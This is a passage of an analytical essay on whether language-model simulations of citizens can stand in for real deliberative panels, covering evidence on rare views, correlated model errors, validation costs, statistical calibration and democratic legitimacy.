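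The last column is stronger evidence. Suppose people's average support for approving a medicine is 70 out of 100, the accountant who objects to testing on horseshoe crab extract answers 10, and her twin answers 65. Her deviation from the average is −60, and her twin's is −5. The researchers calculated how closely such deviations matched across all the people and questions in a dataset. The match was weak, but it almost vanished when the researchers paired people with other people's twins, so the twins did use their personas.

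### Opinions on particular questions

Some deviations are noise, such as a careless click, and no model could predict them. *Item-Mean Surrogates* estimates how much is noise using Twin-2K-500, whose participants answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart. About 61 per cent of the variation around the average persisted between the two occasions. Only 6 of those 61 points came from some people's tendency to give higher or lower answers to everything, and the other 55 came from people's stable reactions to particular questions.

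The twins recovered about a tenth of that question-specific part. A person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58 per cent, so the opinions were predictable with the right information. The accountant's objection would belong to the question-specific part, because it is a firm opinion on one subject that can't be inferred from her general traits. The study did not examine rare opinions separately.

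Richer personas helped only a little. In the 19-study test, the share of variation explained rose from 0.1 per cent with an empty persona to 2.2 per cent with demographic traits and 4.4 per cent with each person's full survey record. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than the older GPT-4.1. A simple regression explained 9 per cent using the same records, but it could also learn from other participants' answers to the target question.

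This seems to contradict the results of Park and colleagues, whose agents beat the most common answer by 10 to 13 points. The studies used different scores and models, but the subject of the questions probably matters most. In Twin-2K-500, the twins recovered about a quarter of the stable question-specific variation on ten questions about government policies and less than 1 per cent on the others. Park and colleagues' interviews covered people's lives and their views on society, which the GSS also covers. Even so, the interviews contained an explicit answer to only about one question in ten and some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten.

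A rich record therefore helps when it contains something relevant to the question. But nobody can know in advance what to record for an unfamiliar question. If the accountant's interviewer never asked about medicine or animals, two hours of conversation might not reveal her objection.

### Fine-tuning can give opinions to the wrong people

*Item-Mean Surrogates* also compared digital twins before and after fine-tuning on human answers. In the 19-study test, fine-tuning nearly eliminated variance collapse, raising the spread of simulated answers from 63 to 93 per cent of the real spread. But the question-specific variation that the twins recovered fell from 4.3 to 1.7 percentage points, and the typical gap between their average answers and the real averages grew from 8.6 to 20.3 points out of 100. In Twin-2K-500, the fine-tuned twins also recovered less of the question-specific variation than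 the originals.

In a simulated panel, this would restore some of the missing disagreement but assign many of the opinions to agents whose histories do not support them. The total vote might look more realistic, but the discussion might not, because each agent has to explain its position using its assigned history.

The experiments dataset shows that fine-tuning on individuals can fail on new material. A model trained on 170 studies explained 7.6 per cent of the variation around the average in those studies but only 0.7 per cent in 40 others. GPT-4o-mini, with no such training, explained 1.8 per cent in the same 40. Another training method did better on new studies but only matched GPT-4o-mini. The gains Suh and colleagues found on unseen questions were for groups' answers, so they do not show that a fine-tuned agent would represent a particular person better.

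### A pilot sample of 74 people

A government or company without thousands of survey questions or two-hour interviews can usually still afford a pilot survey. In *Beyond the Mean*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how far a small pilot could improve a simulation of the wider population. They used a South Korean survey from May 2020 in which 1,466 people judged the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false claims about COVID-19. They picked 74 respondents at random as the pilot and tried to predict the answers of the other 1,392.

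They fine-tuned two versions of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. One wrote its answers as text, and the other had an added component that chose directly from the answer categories. They also tried larger prompts containing five pilot respondents' answers, prompts with no pilot data, and a method that statistically corrects simulated averages.

The researchers gave every person a discernment score, equal to their average accuracy rating for true claims minus their average for false ones. They then measured how well each simulation matched the spread of these scores, each individual's score, and the relationships between the scores and 12 characteristics such as age, education and open-mindedness.

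The version with the added component did best overall and came much closer to the real spread of scores than any other method. On relationships and individuals, however, its lead over a model that had no pilot data and was asked about one claim at a time was small enough to be due to chance. The fine-tuned version that wrote text did worse than that model on all three measures. Agents in a simulated deliberation have to speak, but the version that did best was trained only to choose a category.

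The best version's results also varied between groups. In the next table, a perfect result is 1 for relationships and individual scores, and 0 for the spread.

| Group | People | Relationships | Individual scores | Distance from real spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,392 | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Conservatives | 215 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Independents | 812 | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Liberals | 365 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
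| Aged 55–69 | 434 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.18 |

The simulation did poorly at identifying which characteristics went with good discernment among conservatives. If the pilot of 74 people matched the rest of the sample, it contained only about 11 conservatives, so the model had few examples to learn from.

The gap is uncertain because the plausible range for the conservatives' score on relationships runs from 0.00 to 0.65, and relationships in a sample of 215 are noisy even among real people. Individual scores were less accurate within every political group than overall, which suggests part of the overall accuracy came from telling the groups apart. Choi and colleagues call the subgroup differences suggestive and tested only one survey, one pilot sample and one training run.

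Conservatives made up 15 per cent of the people in this test, so their views are not rare. A random pilot of 74 people would usually include nobody with a view as rare as the accountant's.

### How many people it takes to hear a rare view

Suppose that developers want to hear from 30 people who share the accountant's view. Thirty is a modest target. It was the smallest group that the July 2026 scaling study would accept, and if half of the 30 said that a synthetic substitute would satisfy them, the margin of error would be about 18 percentage points either way. If one person in 1,000 holds the view, the sample must contain

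30 ÷ 0.001 = 30,000 people.

This gives only about a 50 per cent chance of reaching 30 holders, because the number varies from sample to sample. To be 95 per cent sure, the developers would need to sample almost 40,000 people. For a view held by one person in 10,000, both figures are ten times larger.

Park and colleagues paid each participant 60 dollars for the interview and the first round of surveys. Paying 30,000 people the same amount would cost 1.8 million dollars and provide about 60,000 hours of interviews. A large company could afford this, and the sample would also include holders of many other rare views. Recording deliberations among 30,000 people would cost far more, 90 million dollars if a panel of 100 costs 300,000. In either case, the accountant's view would appear in the data only if somebody raised the subject.

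The best reply is that developers don't need to rely on a random sample. They can recruit people with rare views through, for instance, animal-welfare groups or patients' associations. They can also put one screening question to 30,000 people in a cheap survey and interview only the 30 or so who give the unusual answer. At 60 dollars each, those interviews would cost about 1,800 dollars. Developers can then give these people more weight in training than their numbers would warrant, as Suh and colleagues did with small religious groups.

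This would work well for known minorities, and it makes the 30,000 figure much less of a problem. But developers have to know that a view exists before they can write a screening question or choose an association to contact. People who join an association may also be more committed, and better at arguing their case, than others who share their opinion, and the accountant may not belong to any group.

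Open questions can reveal views that nobody had listed. If developers asked roughly 3,000 people what would make them refuse a medicine, they would very probably hear the accountant's objection at least once, and they could then recruit others who share it. But they would still have to recognise that one odd answer was a serious conviction, and they would have to ask about the right subject, which is impossible before the question has arisen. For each new question, they would need to consult thousands of real people to find out which views the simulation should include.

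## The argument from risk: hidden errors and high stakes

A developer who doesn't consult thousands of people about every new question has to accept some risk that the simulation has left something out. Leike warned against taking much of that risk on important decisions but did not spell out the argument. It seems to need four premises:

1. Simulations make more mistakes on rare views and new questions than on familiar ones.
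2. People who rely on a simulation will often fail to notice these mistakes.
3. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistake, so adding agents does not remove it.
4. High-stakes decisions are often new, and they often fall hardest on small groups.

If all four hold, a simulated panel is most likely to fail, without warning, where failure does the most harm.

### New questions and rare views

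Several comparisons support the claim about new questions. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) lists earlier failures of simulated panels. In one case, simulated answers came within about 4 percentage points of the real result on a divisive question that pollsters often ask, but missed by 10 to 18 points on new questions about immigration. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026), language models matched 52 per cent of people's answers to questions the models had not seen, while a conventional statistical model trained on the same population matched 58 per cent. The gap was widest on a question about sovereignty, where the language models matched 23 per cent and the statistical model matched 56 per cent.

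In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) ask when a simulation can count as evidence about real people. They cite a project that reran published experiments with language models as participants. The models reproduced 77 per cent of main effects, but only 42 per cent on socially sensitive topics such as race and gender. The paper also cites a review of 53 studies comparing models with people, only one of which used new scenarios, so most of the encouraging results come from familiar scenarios.

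The claim about rare views has less support. Theory predicts it, and simulated panels omit answers that some real people give, but no known study has sorted errors by how rare the human view was.

### Errors that good scores conceal

These mistakes would matter less if somebody reliably caught them, but they can be hard to spot in a transcript. In the Korean experiment, agents talking to themselves scored as well for reasoned argument as agents in discussion. Hullman and colleagues describe studies in which readers could not tell human answers from model answers, and the researchers took this as evidence that the simulation was valid. This only tests whether an answer is plausible, and an invented objection to a medicine can be plausible even if nobody holds it.

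Numerical checks can miss errors too. Suppose a model slightly overestimates how much one party's voters give to charity and underestimates how much the other party's voters give. The overall average may be right even though the difference between the parties is wrong. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which 90 per cent of a model's labels were correct, yet an estimate calculated from them was off by about 30 per cent, and its 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 per cent of the time. Tigre and Souto cite early work on GPT-3, in which the model's simulated votes correlated with real ones at 0.90 to 0.94 overall but at about 0.02 among independents in 2020.

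Kumagae and Kaneko prove that one published score cannot detect even gross errors. If someone shuffles the real answers to each question separately among the members of a demographic group, one "person" might now want both much lower taxes and much higher public spending, and the group may contain nobody who resembles a real member. The score is still perfect, because it compares how answers to different questions vary together from group to group.

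This is the best-supported of the four premises, although some errors are visible. Before discussion, the six models' answers in the Korean test differed so widely that anyone comparing them would have known most were wrong. After discussion, all six had the same wrong majority, which made this warning sign much weaker.

### Mistakes that models share

If every pair of votes in a panel of n has a correlation of ρ, the panel's average is only as precise as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. If we assume a correlation of 0.5, 100 simulated agents give an average about as precise as that of two independent votes. Members of a real panel also influence and resemble each other, but the simulated agents all share one set of model parameters.

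Using models from different companies only partly protects against shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they chose at random among the three wrong answers. Accurate models shared more errors than weak ones, even across companies, so better models may not solve the problem.

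*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found something similar on legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, so the vote sometimes rejected a correct answer.

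Jo (2026) cautions in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that the amount of excess agreement depends on how we expect independent models to behave and on which models and questions we compare. Even unrelated test-takers will often choose the same wrong answer if it is especially tempting, so 33 per cent is probably too low a baseline. These tests also have correct answers, which questions of value do not. The closest evidence on deliberation is the Korean test, in which models from four companies ended with the same wrong majority on one topic. Shared error is well established for factual tests and likely, but not proven, for deliberation.

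Shared mistakes can also accumulate over many decisions. Kim and colleagues simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job description. If 20 employers ranked people at random, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, so not every rejection was a mistake, but the employers tended to reject the same people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) cites theoretical work on the extreme case, in which institutions all use one model and their errors are perfectly correlated. A developer that settled thousands of disputes with one simulator would be close to that extreme.

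### Are important decisions unusual?

The premise that high-stakes decisions are often new, and that small groups often bear most of the harm, is largely conjecture, since nobody in this literature seems to have counted how often either is true. It does fit some cases. A half-built nuclear plant is an unusual subject, and its neighbours have more at stake than people far away. Governments also tend to convene panels when their usual procedures have failed to settle a question, so panels are more likely to face unusual questions. But many expensive decisions recur, such as which medicines a health service will pay for or how a city sets its yearly budget.

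The case for caution holds even without this premise, because a low error rate on an ordinary question is still too high if a mistake would do enough harm.

### A rule for skipping the panel

A simulation saves the cost of a real panel, C. In return, the decision-maker accepts an added chance of a harmful error, Δp, which would do harm H. To keep expected losses down, they should skip the panel only if

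Δp × H < C.

The added chance, Δp, is the simulation's chance of a harmful error minus the panel's, because real panels also make mistakes. If a panel costs $300,000 and a wrong decision would do $50 million of harm, the simulation is worth using only when Δp is below 300,000/50,000,000, or 0.6 per cent. If it caused one extra error in every 100 decisions, it would save $300,000 per decision but add an average of $500,000 in harm.

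Both figures are assumptions, although the first is in line with Leike's estimate. The stakes in the Korean case were higher. If stopping the reactors would have cost about 2.5 billion dollars, as the reactors' supporters claimed, and the panel had cost as much as 10 million dollars, the rule would have allowed an added risk of 0.4 per cent.

The simple rule leaves out delay. If waiting eight weeks for the panel would cost $8 million, the panel's cost rises to $8.3 million and the limit to 16.6 per cent. A simulated panel may therefore be a reasonable first response in an emergency. The rule also ignores how the harm is distributed. A $50 million loss could be $50 each for a million people or $50,000 each for a thousand. Anyone who thinks concentrated losses are worse should set H higher when a small group would bear them, which lowers the limit.

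### What it costs to prove a simulation safe

The direct way to measure the error rate is to hold real panels on the same questions and count how often the simulation reaches a different decision. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n comparisons is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3/p, which is known as the rule of three. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 0.6 per cent, a developer would need about 500 comparisons with no errors. At $300,000 each, the panels would cost $150 million.

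Using cheaper panels would not reduce the cost of proving that a simulation is safe enough for one decision. The limit on the error rate is C/H, so the test needs about 3H/C panels. At C each, they cost about 3H in total, which is three times the harm that the decision could do. The table shows more exact figures for $300,000 panels.

| Assumed harm | Highest acceptable added risk | Comparisons without a failure | Cost of the panels |
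|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 30% | 9 | $2.7 million |
| $5 million | 6% | 49 | $14.7 million |
| $50 million | 0.6% | 498 | $149 million |
| $500 million | 0.06% | 4,992 | $1.5 billion |

A good simulator could easily fail the test. With a true failure rate of 0.3 per cent, half the limit, it would have only a 22 per cent chance of completing 500 comparisons without a failure. After one failure, the developer would need about 790 comparisons in all to pass.

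Real panels would sometimes disagree with each other too. If the public splits 52 to 48 on a question, a random panel of 100 will have a majority for the less popular side about three times in ten. The developer would therefore have to count only differences that could do serious harm, and deciding which ones qualify takes judgement.

The 95 per cent standard may also be stricter than necessary, because the decision rule uses the expected error rate, not an upper limit. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that prior information is especially valuable when a test has produced no failures, and that deliberately conservative bounds can be counterproductive. Someone who began by considering every failure rate equally likely would expect a rate below 0.6 per cent after 165 comparisons without a failure. Someone who began as though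 two of ten earlier comparisons had failed would need 324 more without a failure to expect the same, at a cost of $97 million. The pessimistic starting point seems fairer, because the simulations failed the Korean comparison.

### Spreading the cost over many decisions

One validation can serve many decisions. Suppose it costs $150 million and the true added risk turns out to be 0.3 per cent. For each decision with $50 million at stake, using the simulation then saves $300,000 on the panel but adds $150,000 in expected harm, a net saving of $150,000. The validation pays for itself after 1,000 such decisions. If the added risk were 0.6 per cent, it would never pay for itself, because the expected harm would equal the saving on the panel.

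This works only while new cases resemble the tested ones. Hullman and colleagues explain that researchers can estimate a model's accuracy over a whole set of cases if they define the set in advance and test a random sample from it. An AI company could do this with a set such as all the disputes that users raise about a chatbot in a month. But a decision about a half-built reactor doesn't belong to a large set of similar cases that anyone could sample.

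Tigre and Souto add that their checks apply only to a particular family of questions, language model version, prompt, population and time. A developer that replaced its model every few months would have to repeat at least part of the validation each time.

### Cheap and reversible choices

The same rule favours simulation when little is at stake. If a wrong answer would do $100,000 of harm, a $300,000 panel isn't worth convening even if the simulation is always wrong. Most individual disputes about a chatbot's reply involve far less potential harm. A town trying out a new layout for its market square could also reasonably rely on a simulation, because it can move the stalls back if people dislike the result.

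However, a choice is reversible in practice only if somebody notices the mistake, and the harm from small decisions can add up. A million rulings that each do $50 of harm cost $50 million. If one simulator makes the same mistake in all of them, the developer should apply the rule to the whole policy rather than to each ruling.

### Correcting the simulation with human answers

Checking a simulation against a whole human panel is expensive. Statistical calibration, a method for correcting survey estimates, is cheaper. Researchers collect some human answers to the question they want to study and use them to correct the simulated ones. Hullman and colleagues contrast this with what they call heuristic validation, in which researchers show that simulated answers resemble real ones in some cases and assume that they will in others. They argue that heuristic validation cannot rule out systematic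 bias.

Suppose a regulator wants to know what share of people support approving a medicine. It asks 100 people, and 40 per cent say yes. A model simulating the same 100 people gives 55 per cent, so it overestimates support by 15 points. The model then simulates 10,000 other people from the same population and gives 57 per cent. Subtracting the 15 points gives a corrected estimate of 42 per cent. More refined versions of this method also choose how much weight to give the model, so that an inaccurate model has little influence.

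The method guarantees that, as the samples grow, the corrected estimate approaches the true value and its confidence intervals become reliable, even if the model is badly biased. This holds only if the human and simulated samples represent the same population, or researchers reweight them so that they do, and if the model has not trained on the answers in those samples. Hullman and colleagues stress that "no method can guarantee unbiased estimates for a single finite sample".

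Simulated answers add little to human ones. In one study of moral dilemmas, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human decisions made the sample about as informative as 11,275 human ones. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested combining simulated and human answers to questions about diet, living standards and the Supreme Court. With 100 human answers per question, this reduced the average error of four kinds of simulation from 35–86 per cent to about 3–5 per cent. But the accuracy came mostly from the human answers, since the largest gain in precision over using them alone was equivalent to surveying 14 per cent more people.

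### An accurate average can hide a missing group

The guarantee covers whatever quantity the researchers chose to correct, usually an average over the whole population. If a simulation overestimates support among a 1 per cent group by 50 points, the overall average rises by only half a point. A random sample of 100 people contains one member of that group on average, and has a 37 per cent chance of containing none. Researchers who wanted 100 members of the group to correct its own average would need a random sample of about 10,000 people.

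Correction can make estimates less accurate even for large groups. When Krsteski and colleagues applied one overall correction to estimates of how much people had eaten, the error fell for six of seven groups but rose from 4.6 to 7.3 per cent for women, who were about half the sample. They warn that correcting a simulation with sparse or unrepresentative human data could shift it towards majority patterns and leave minority answers wrong.

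Non-response causes a further problem. Tigre and Souto tested a more elaborate correction that allows for it. When the chance of responding depended on the missing answers themselves, the correction's supposed 95 per cent intervals almost never contained the true value. People whose rare views come from distrust of institutions may well refuse to take part because of that distrust.

In simulated deliberation, the method corrects a number but leaves the simulated answers unchanged, so it cannot add an argument that no agent made. Even after Kumagae and Kaneko adjusted simulated answers to match the real totals on every question within each demographic group, the simulations covered real people less well than another human sample did. Correcting an estimate of what people think after deliberation also requires answers from people who have deliberated, which means convening a real panel.

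Supporters of corrected estimates accept such limits. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) permits these estimates only after they pass a check against human answers, and its method does not cover safety-critical claims without independent human validation.

### Real panels miss rare views too

Real panels can also miss rare views, so it may seem unfair to fault simulations for missing them. If 1 per cent of the public holds a view, a random panel of 150 people has a 22 per cent chance of including nobody who holds it. A simulation might even do better, because a developer can easily add an agent for any rare view they know about.

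This is a good objection to any claim that panels are safe because they represent everyone, and it is why the decision rule counts only the added chance of error. But when the stakes are high, a small difference in risk is enough to justify a panel. Suppose a simulation omits the 1 per cent group 30 per cent of the time, a panel omits it 22 per cent of the time, and one omission in ten leads to a harmful decision. The simulation's added risk of a harmful decision is then 0.08 × 0.1, or 0.8 per cent, which is above the 0.6 per cent limit in the $50 million example.

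A random panel also omits people by chance, so the groups it misses vary from panel to panel. Three successive panels of 150 people would all miss a particular group making up 1 per cent of the population only about once in 100 times. A model that cannot represent that group may omit it every time, however many agents the developer adds. Kumagae and Kaneko had three open models generate 10,000 respondents for each demographic group in an American survey, and the simulated respondents still covered the real people less well than another 100 real people would have.

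Panel members can also report views they do not hold. Someone who does not object to crab-tested medicines may mention a sister who does.

### When the alternative is no deliberation

Often nobody would have convened a human panel anyway. Leike complained that companies were deciding most value questions alone, and even a mediocre simulation might improve on that by raising an objection the staff had overlooked. In such cases, the simulation's error rate should be compared with the staff's, which nobody seems to have measured either.

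Lack of money is a weak reason to use a simulation instead of a human panel when the stakes are high, since a $300,000 panel costs 0.6 per cent of a $50 million loss. But a small town that must decide about a flood barrier may be unable to raise $300,000, and a government that has to act within days may not have time to convene a panel. In such cases a simulation may be the best option available, as long as officials do not treat its result as the public's view.

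## Legitimacy, and uses that keep real people in the process

The argument from risk applies only if simulations make mistakes. If a simulated panel always reached the same verdict as a real one, with the same split of votes and the same reasons, even on new questions and rare views, a government could skip the real panel at no added risk. Whether it could let the simulation settle a public decision would still depend on what makes such decisions legitimate, meaning that even people who lose have good reason to accept them.

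### The case for letting an accurate simulation decide

A mini-public already stands in for the wider public. In 2017, 471 South Koreans in effect decided the future of two reactors for a country of about 50 million people. If the others could accept the verdict because the panel resembled them, perhaps they could also accept one from an exact simulated copy. It could be used for thousands of questions a year and could represent people who cannot leave a job or a sick parent for three days.

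In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) oppose most formal uses of language models in democracy. However, they point out that elected politicians often represent voters badly, and that an AI agent that tracked one citizen's judgements could represent that citizen more faithfully. They consider such agents infeasible at present but think the experiment is worth running.

Even if a pollster could predict every vote, few people would agree to cancel the election. Voters would lose their control over the outcome, and the losers would have to take the pollster's word for it instead of watching the count. Predicting the winner correctly would not give that person any authority to govern.

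### Six democratic values

Lazar and Manuali list six values that democratic institutions serve. The first three matter in themselves and the others for what they achieve. The last column below applies each value to the perfectly accurate simulation.

| Value | Meaning | Could the simulation supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | Every citizen has an equal say over political power | No, because no citizen has a say |
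| Authorisation | Those who hold power act with the public's permission and answer to it | Only if an accountable official adopts the result |
| Participation | Citizens develop civic virtue by taking part | No |
| Conciliation | Opponents find compromises, and losers have clear reasons to accept defeat | Partly, but losers could not easily check the procedure |
| Transformation | People change their preferences by engaging with each other | No, because only the agents change |
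| Collective intelligence | Pooling what people know improves decisions | Yes, as well as the panel it copies |

Much of Lazar and Manuali's argument concerns conciliation, for which people with opposing interests need a procedure that is fair, simple, secure, transparent and open to challenge. A majority vote meets these conditions if a constitution protects basic rights and persistent minorities. Nobody can inspect a language model's reasoning the way anyone can check a vote count, and the losers cannot rule out that somebody steered it. Lazar and Manuali conclude that neural networks do not meet the conditions now and arguably never will.

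A developer could answer part of this objection by publishing the model, the personas and the settings, so that anyone could rerun the deliberation. That would expose tampering with the run, but it would not show whether training had biased the model towards one side. A perfectly accurate simulation would have no such bias, but the losing side could not know the simulation was accurate without convening a real panel.

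The objections about participation and transformation are firmer because they follow from the absence of people, which making the model more transparent would not change. Lazar and Manuali accept that a better design could let simulated agents revise their opinions, but citizens still would not meet an opponent and see the question from that person's side.

Lazar and Manuali think equality and authorisation matter much more when a state uses its coercive power than when a developer sets conversational norms for a chatbot. Many of Leike's examples were about such norms, so his proposal is easier to defend as legitimate than a simulated vote on a nuclear plant would be.

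### Politics as a practice of citizens

The Cosmos Institute's essay *Politics Cannot be Simulated* treats participation as central to the purpose of civic life. It distinguishes two purposes of politics. Aggregation collects people's preferences and turns them into decisions. Formation makes people better citizens by making them jointly responsible for decisions whose consequences they share.

The essay's main example is ancient Athens. The Assembly met about forty times a year, and a lottery filled the Council of Five Hundred, so most male citizens spent a year in government. A few professional administrators could have made decisions faster. Alexis de Tocqueville, who studied American democracy in the 1830s, thought juries were slower than judges and more likely to make legal errors, but valued them because they taught people to take responsibility. On this view, replacing a jury with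 even a perfect simulation would defeat much of the purpose of having one.

The Cosmos Institute also argues that deliberation produces both good decisions and good citizens, because people who have had to revise their views among their peers judge political questions better. If that is right, a country that replaced its panels with simulations for a generation might end up simulating citizens who are worse at judging those questions.

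However, mini-publics give few citizens direct practice in deliberating. If a country with 50 million adults held 100 panels of 100 people every year, about one adult in 5,000 would serve each year, or one in 100 over fifty years. The argument against simulation is stronger for juries, local councils and town meetings, which involve more people more often. Practice also doesn't guarantee good judgement. The Athenian Assembly voted to kill all the adult men of the rebel city of Mytilene and enslave the women and children. Only about a tenth of the people under Athenian rule had political rights.

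### Tools and independent deliberators

Flechtner distinguishes between language models as tools and as epistemic agents. A tool extends the reasoning of people who keep authority over the conclusion, while people give an epistemic agent's contributions weight of their own, as they might a colleague's judgement. Flechtner accepts current models as tools but not as independent deliberators, because simulated groups began with little diversity and gained little from discussion. A perfect simulation would overcome this objection, which is about performance, but the objections about participation would remain.

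Whether a model serves as a deliberator depends on how people use its output. Suppose a health official reads in a simulated panel's output that a synthetic substitute for horseshoe crab extract exists, and that 62 per cent of citizens would approve a new medicine after deliberating. She can check the first claim with a pharmacist, wherever it came from. She has to take the second on trust, because only a real panel could confirm it. If she acts on that percentage, she is treating the model as a deliberator.

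### Results, participation and accountability

The positions differ over why a democratic decision deserves acceptance. People who value the decision only for its result have no reason to refuse a perfect simulation, while those who value it for who took part must refuse even a perfect one.

People who care most about accountability can take a middle position, in which an elected minister could adopt the simulated verdict, defend it in parliament and lose office over it. She would then be making the decision herself and using the simulation as advice, which is how many real mini-publics are used. This works only if she can defend the decision with reasons that do not depend on the simulation's authority. If she said only that the simulation chose it, she would be asking citizens to defer blindly to a procedure, which the political theorist Cristina Lafont has criticised as an anti-democratic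 shortcut.

A perfect simulation could therefore give good advice, but it could settle a public decision only for people who care only about the result. Under most theories of democracy, other things matter too, so Leike's rule that important decisions must involve people does not depend on how accurate simulations become.

### A case for simulation as a complement

Deliberation scholars Rountree and Gastil accept this limit but still argue for running simulations. They would have a language model create personas with different stakes in an issue, hold small-group discussions among them, and report the policy options with the advantages and drawbacks of each. Flechtner counts their proposal among those that assume agents reason much as citizens do. That criticism applies if officials read the report as the public's judgement, but Rountree and Gastil say simulations should help people deliberate,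 not make decisions for them.

They suggest several uses. Facilitators could practise on simulated groups, teachers could run exercises for their classes, and researchers could develop hypotheses before an expensive experiment. In an emergency, a health official could generate a discussion of quarantine rules within minutes, edit the summary, and send it to affected communities for comment within 72 hours. Simulated participants could also voice perspectives missing from a real group, but only when the stakes are low, and never as a substitute for trying to recruit marginalised people.

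Rountree and Gastil think local governments short of money could use simulations in place of advisory citizens' assemblies, which fits less well with the other suggestions. They concede that a discussion without people will not produce the gains in knowledge, political trust and public spirit that researchers have found among real participants.

Their safeguards include checking simulations against human deliberation, supplying sound information, protecting personal data and disclosing how the simulation worked. Disclosure should cover the software, its training data, the prompts, how the results informed the decision, and how many times the organisers ran the simulation. The number of runs matters because organisers could keep only the one they liked. If each run has a 20 per cent chance of favouring a proposal, the chance that at least one of ten runs favours it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89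 per cent.

### Arguments for people to inspect

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, which tested simulated deliberation in Korea, proposes using it to find arguments rather than to predict what the public would decide. In its experiments, the number of distinct reasons agents gave nearly doubled over three rounds, and most agents gave reasons for both sides. The researchers could not test whether real people would give these reasons, because the surveys they used recorded only opinions, not arguments.

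These arguments may offer many reasons for the same few policies, because personas can agree with each other much more than real people do. When personas could choose from the full list of housing policies in a Korean survey, 98.8 per cent put dedicated housing supply among their top two, compared with 33.7 per cent of real people.

Organisers could test the method by comparing its list with the reasons given by a real panel. If the panel gives 40 reasons and the simulation gives 50, of which 30 match, the simulation has missed ten and added 20. The panel would spend some time reading the extra ones, though a few may be good arguments. The missing ones do little damage if the panel still meets, because its members can raise them, but they would be lost if the simulation replaced the panel.

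This protection weakens if people treat the list as complete. Organisers could ask participants for their own reasons before showing them the simulated ones. The accountant who objects to crab-tested medicines could then raise her objection before seeing the list. If she saw the list first and her objection was missing, she might assume that nobody shared it.

### Rehearsing a real assembly

Rountree and Gastil describe facilitator training in the most detail. A trainee watches a simulated discussion and can intervene at any point, and the agents respond. Afterwards the agents comment on the trainee's fairness, quoting what the trainee said. Several trainees can start from the same discussion and compare results, or one trainee can try the same group again. An experienced facilitator then reviews the session and explains what real people might have done differently.

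That review matters because simulated groups may be too easy to manage. In Flechtner's transcripts, agents rarely defended incompatible positions, so a trainee would get little practice with serious conflict. Rehearsal is better suited to finding practical problems, such as a confusing question or an agenda that leaves no time for replies. If a rehearsal misses one, the organisers can still correct the problem when real participants complain.

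### Triage with human review

People can also use a simulation to decide which cases to look at first. Leike's contest button would work partly this way, since a case could go to a human reviewer if the simulated panel disagreed with ChatGPT.

In a hypothetical example, users contest 10,000 answers in a month, and a real panel would overturn 500 of them. The simulation correctly flags 80 per cent of those 500 and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other 9,500. Reviewers therefore receive 400 + 950 = 1,350 cases, which saves them about 87 per cent of the work, but they never see 100 of the answers that a real panel would have overturned.

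A false alarm takes a reviewer a few minutes to check, but nobody sees a wrongly dismissed case. Reviewers could estimate how common wrongly dismissed cases are by checking a random sample of the 8,650 unflagged ones. A sample of 500 would contain about six of the 100 missed answers. But if 20 of the 100 involved the same rare objection, the sample would miss all 20 about 30% of the time. So users with unusual views also need a way to reach a human reviewer if the simulated panel rejects their complaint.

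### How the Habermas Machine predicts rankings

The Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind, uses predictions about people within a process that real people control. It drafts statements that a divided group might jointly accept. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, describes the procedure that Tessler and colleagues published in 2024:

1. Each participant privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
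2. One language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model uses each person's written opinion to predict how much that person would agree with each draft. The system turns these scores into a predicted ranking for everyone.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects the drafts to show the group.
5. Participants rank these drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system uses the criticisms to produce revised drafts, and the participants rank those too.

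The voting rule compares drafts two at a time. Here is an invented example with three drafts:

| Participant | Predicted ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Maya | A, B, C |
| Tom | A, B, C |
| Priya | B, C, A |
| Jon | C, B, A |
| Eve | B, A, C |

Draft B beats A by three votes to two and C by four to one, so B wins. If the model wrongly predicted that Eve would rank A above B, A would beat both other drafts by three to two. One wrong prediction can therefore change which draft wins.

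In a simulated panel, that mistake would go uncorrected. Here, Eve reads draft A, ranks it low and explains what it gets wrong, and the system has to work from her own words in the next round. If the group dislikes every draft, it can reject them all. This protection is incomplete because participants can rank only the drafts they see. If draft B never appears, Eve has to ask for something like it in her criticism.

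### What mediation has achieved

Tessler and colleagues tested the system with 5,734 people in Britain and repeated the test in a virtual citizens' assembly. Participants preferred its statements to those written by human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterward. The system's first statements gave minority opinions weight roughly in proportion to the number of people who held them, and its revised statements gave those opinions more weight.

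This is encouraging for dissenters, but it provides little evidence about very rare views. The groups had at most five members, so even a single dissenter made up at least a fifth of the group. Palomo Hernández also notes that the designers removed questions likely to provoke extremist views or offensive comments, which would exclude some of the subjects where unusual opinions matter most.

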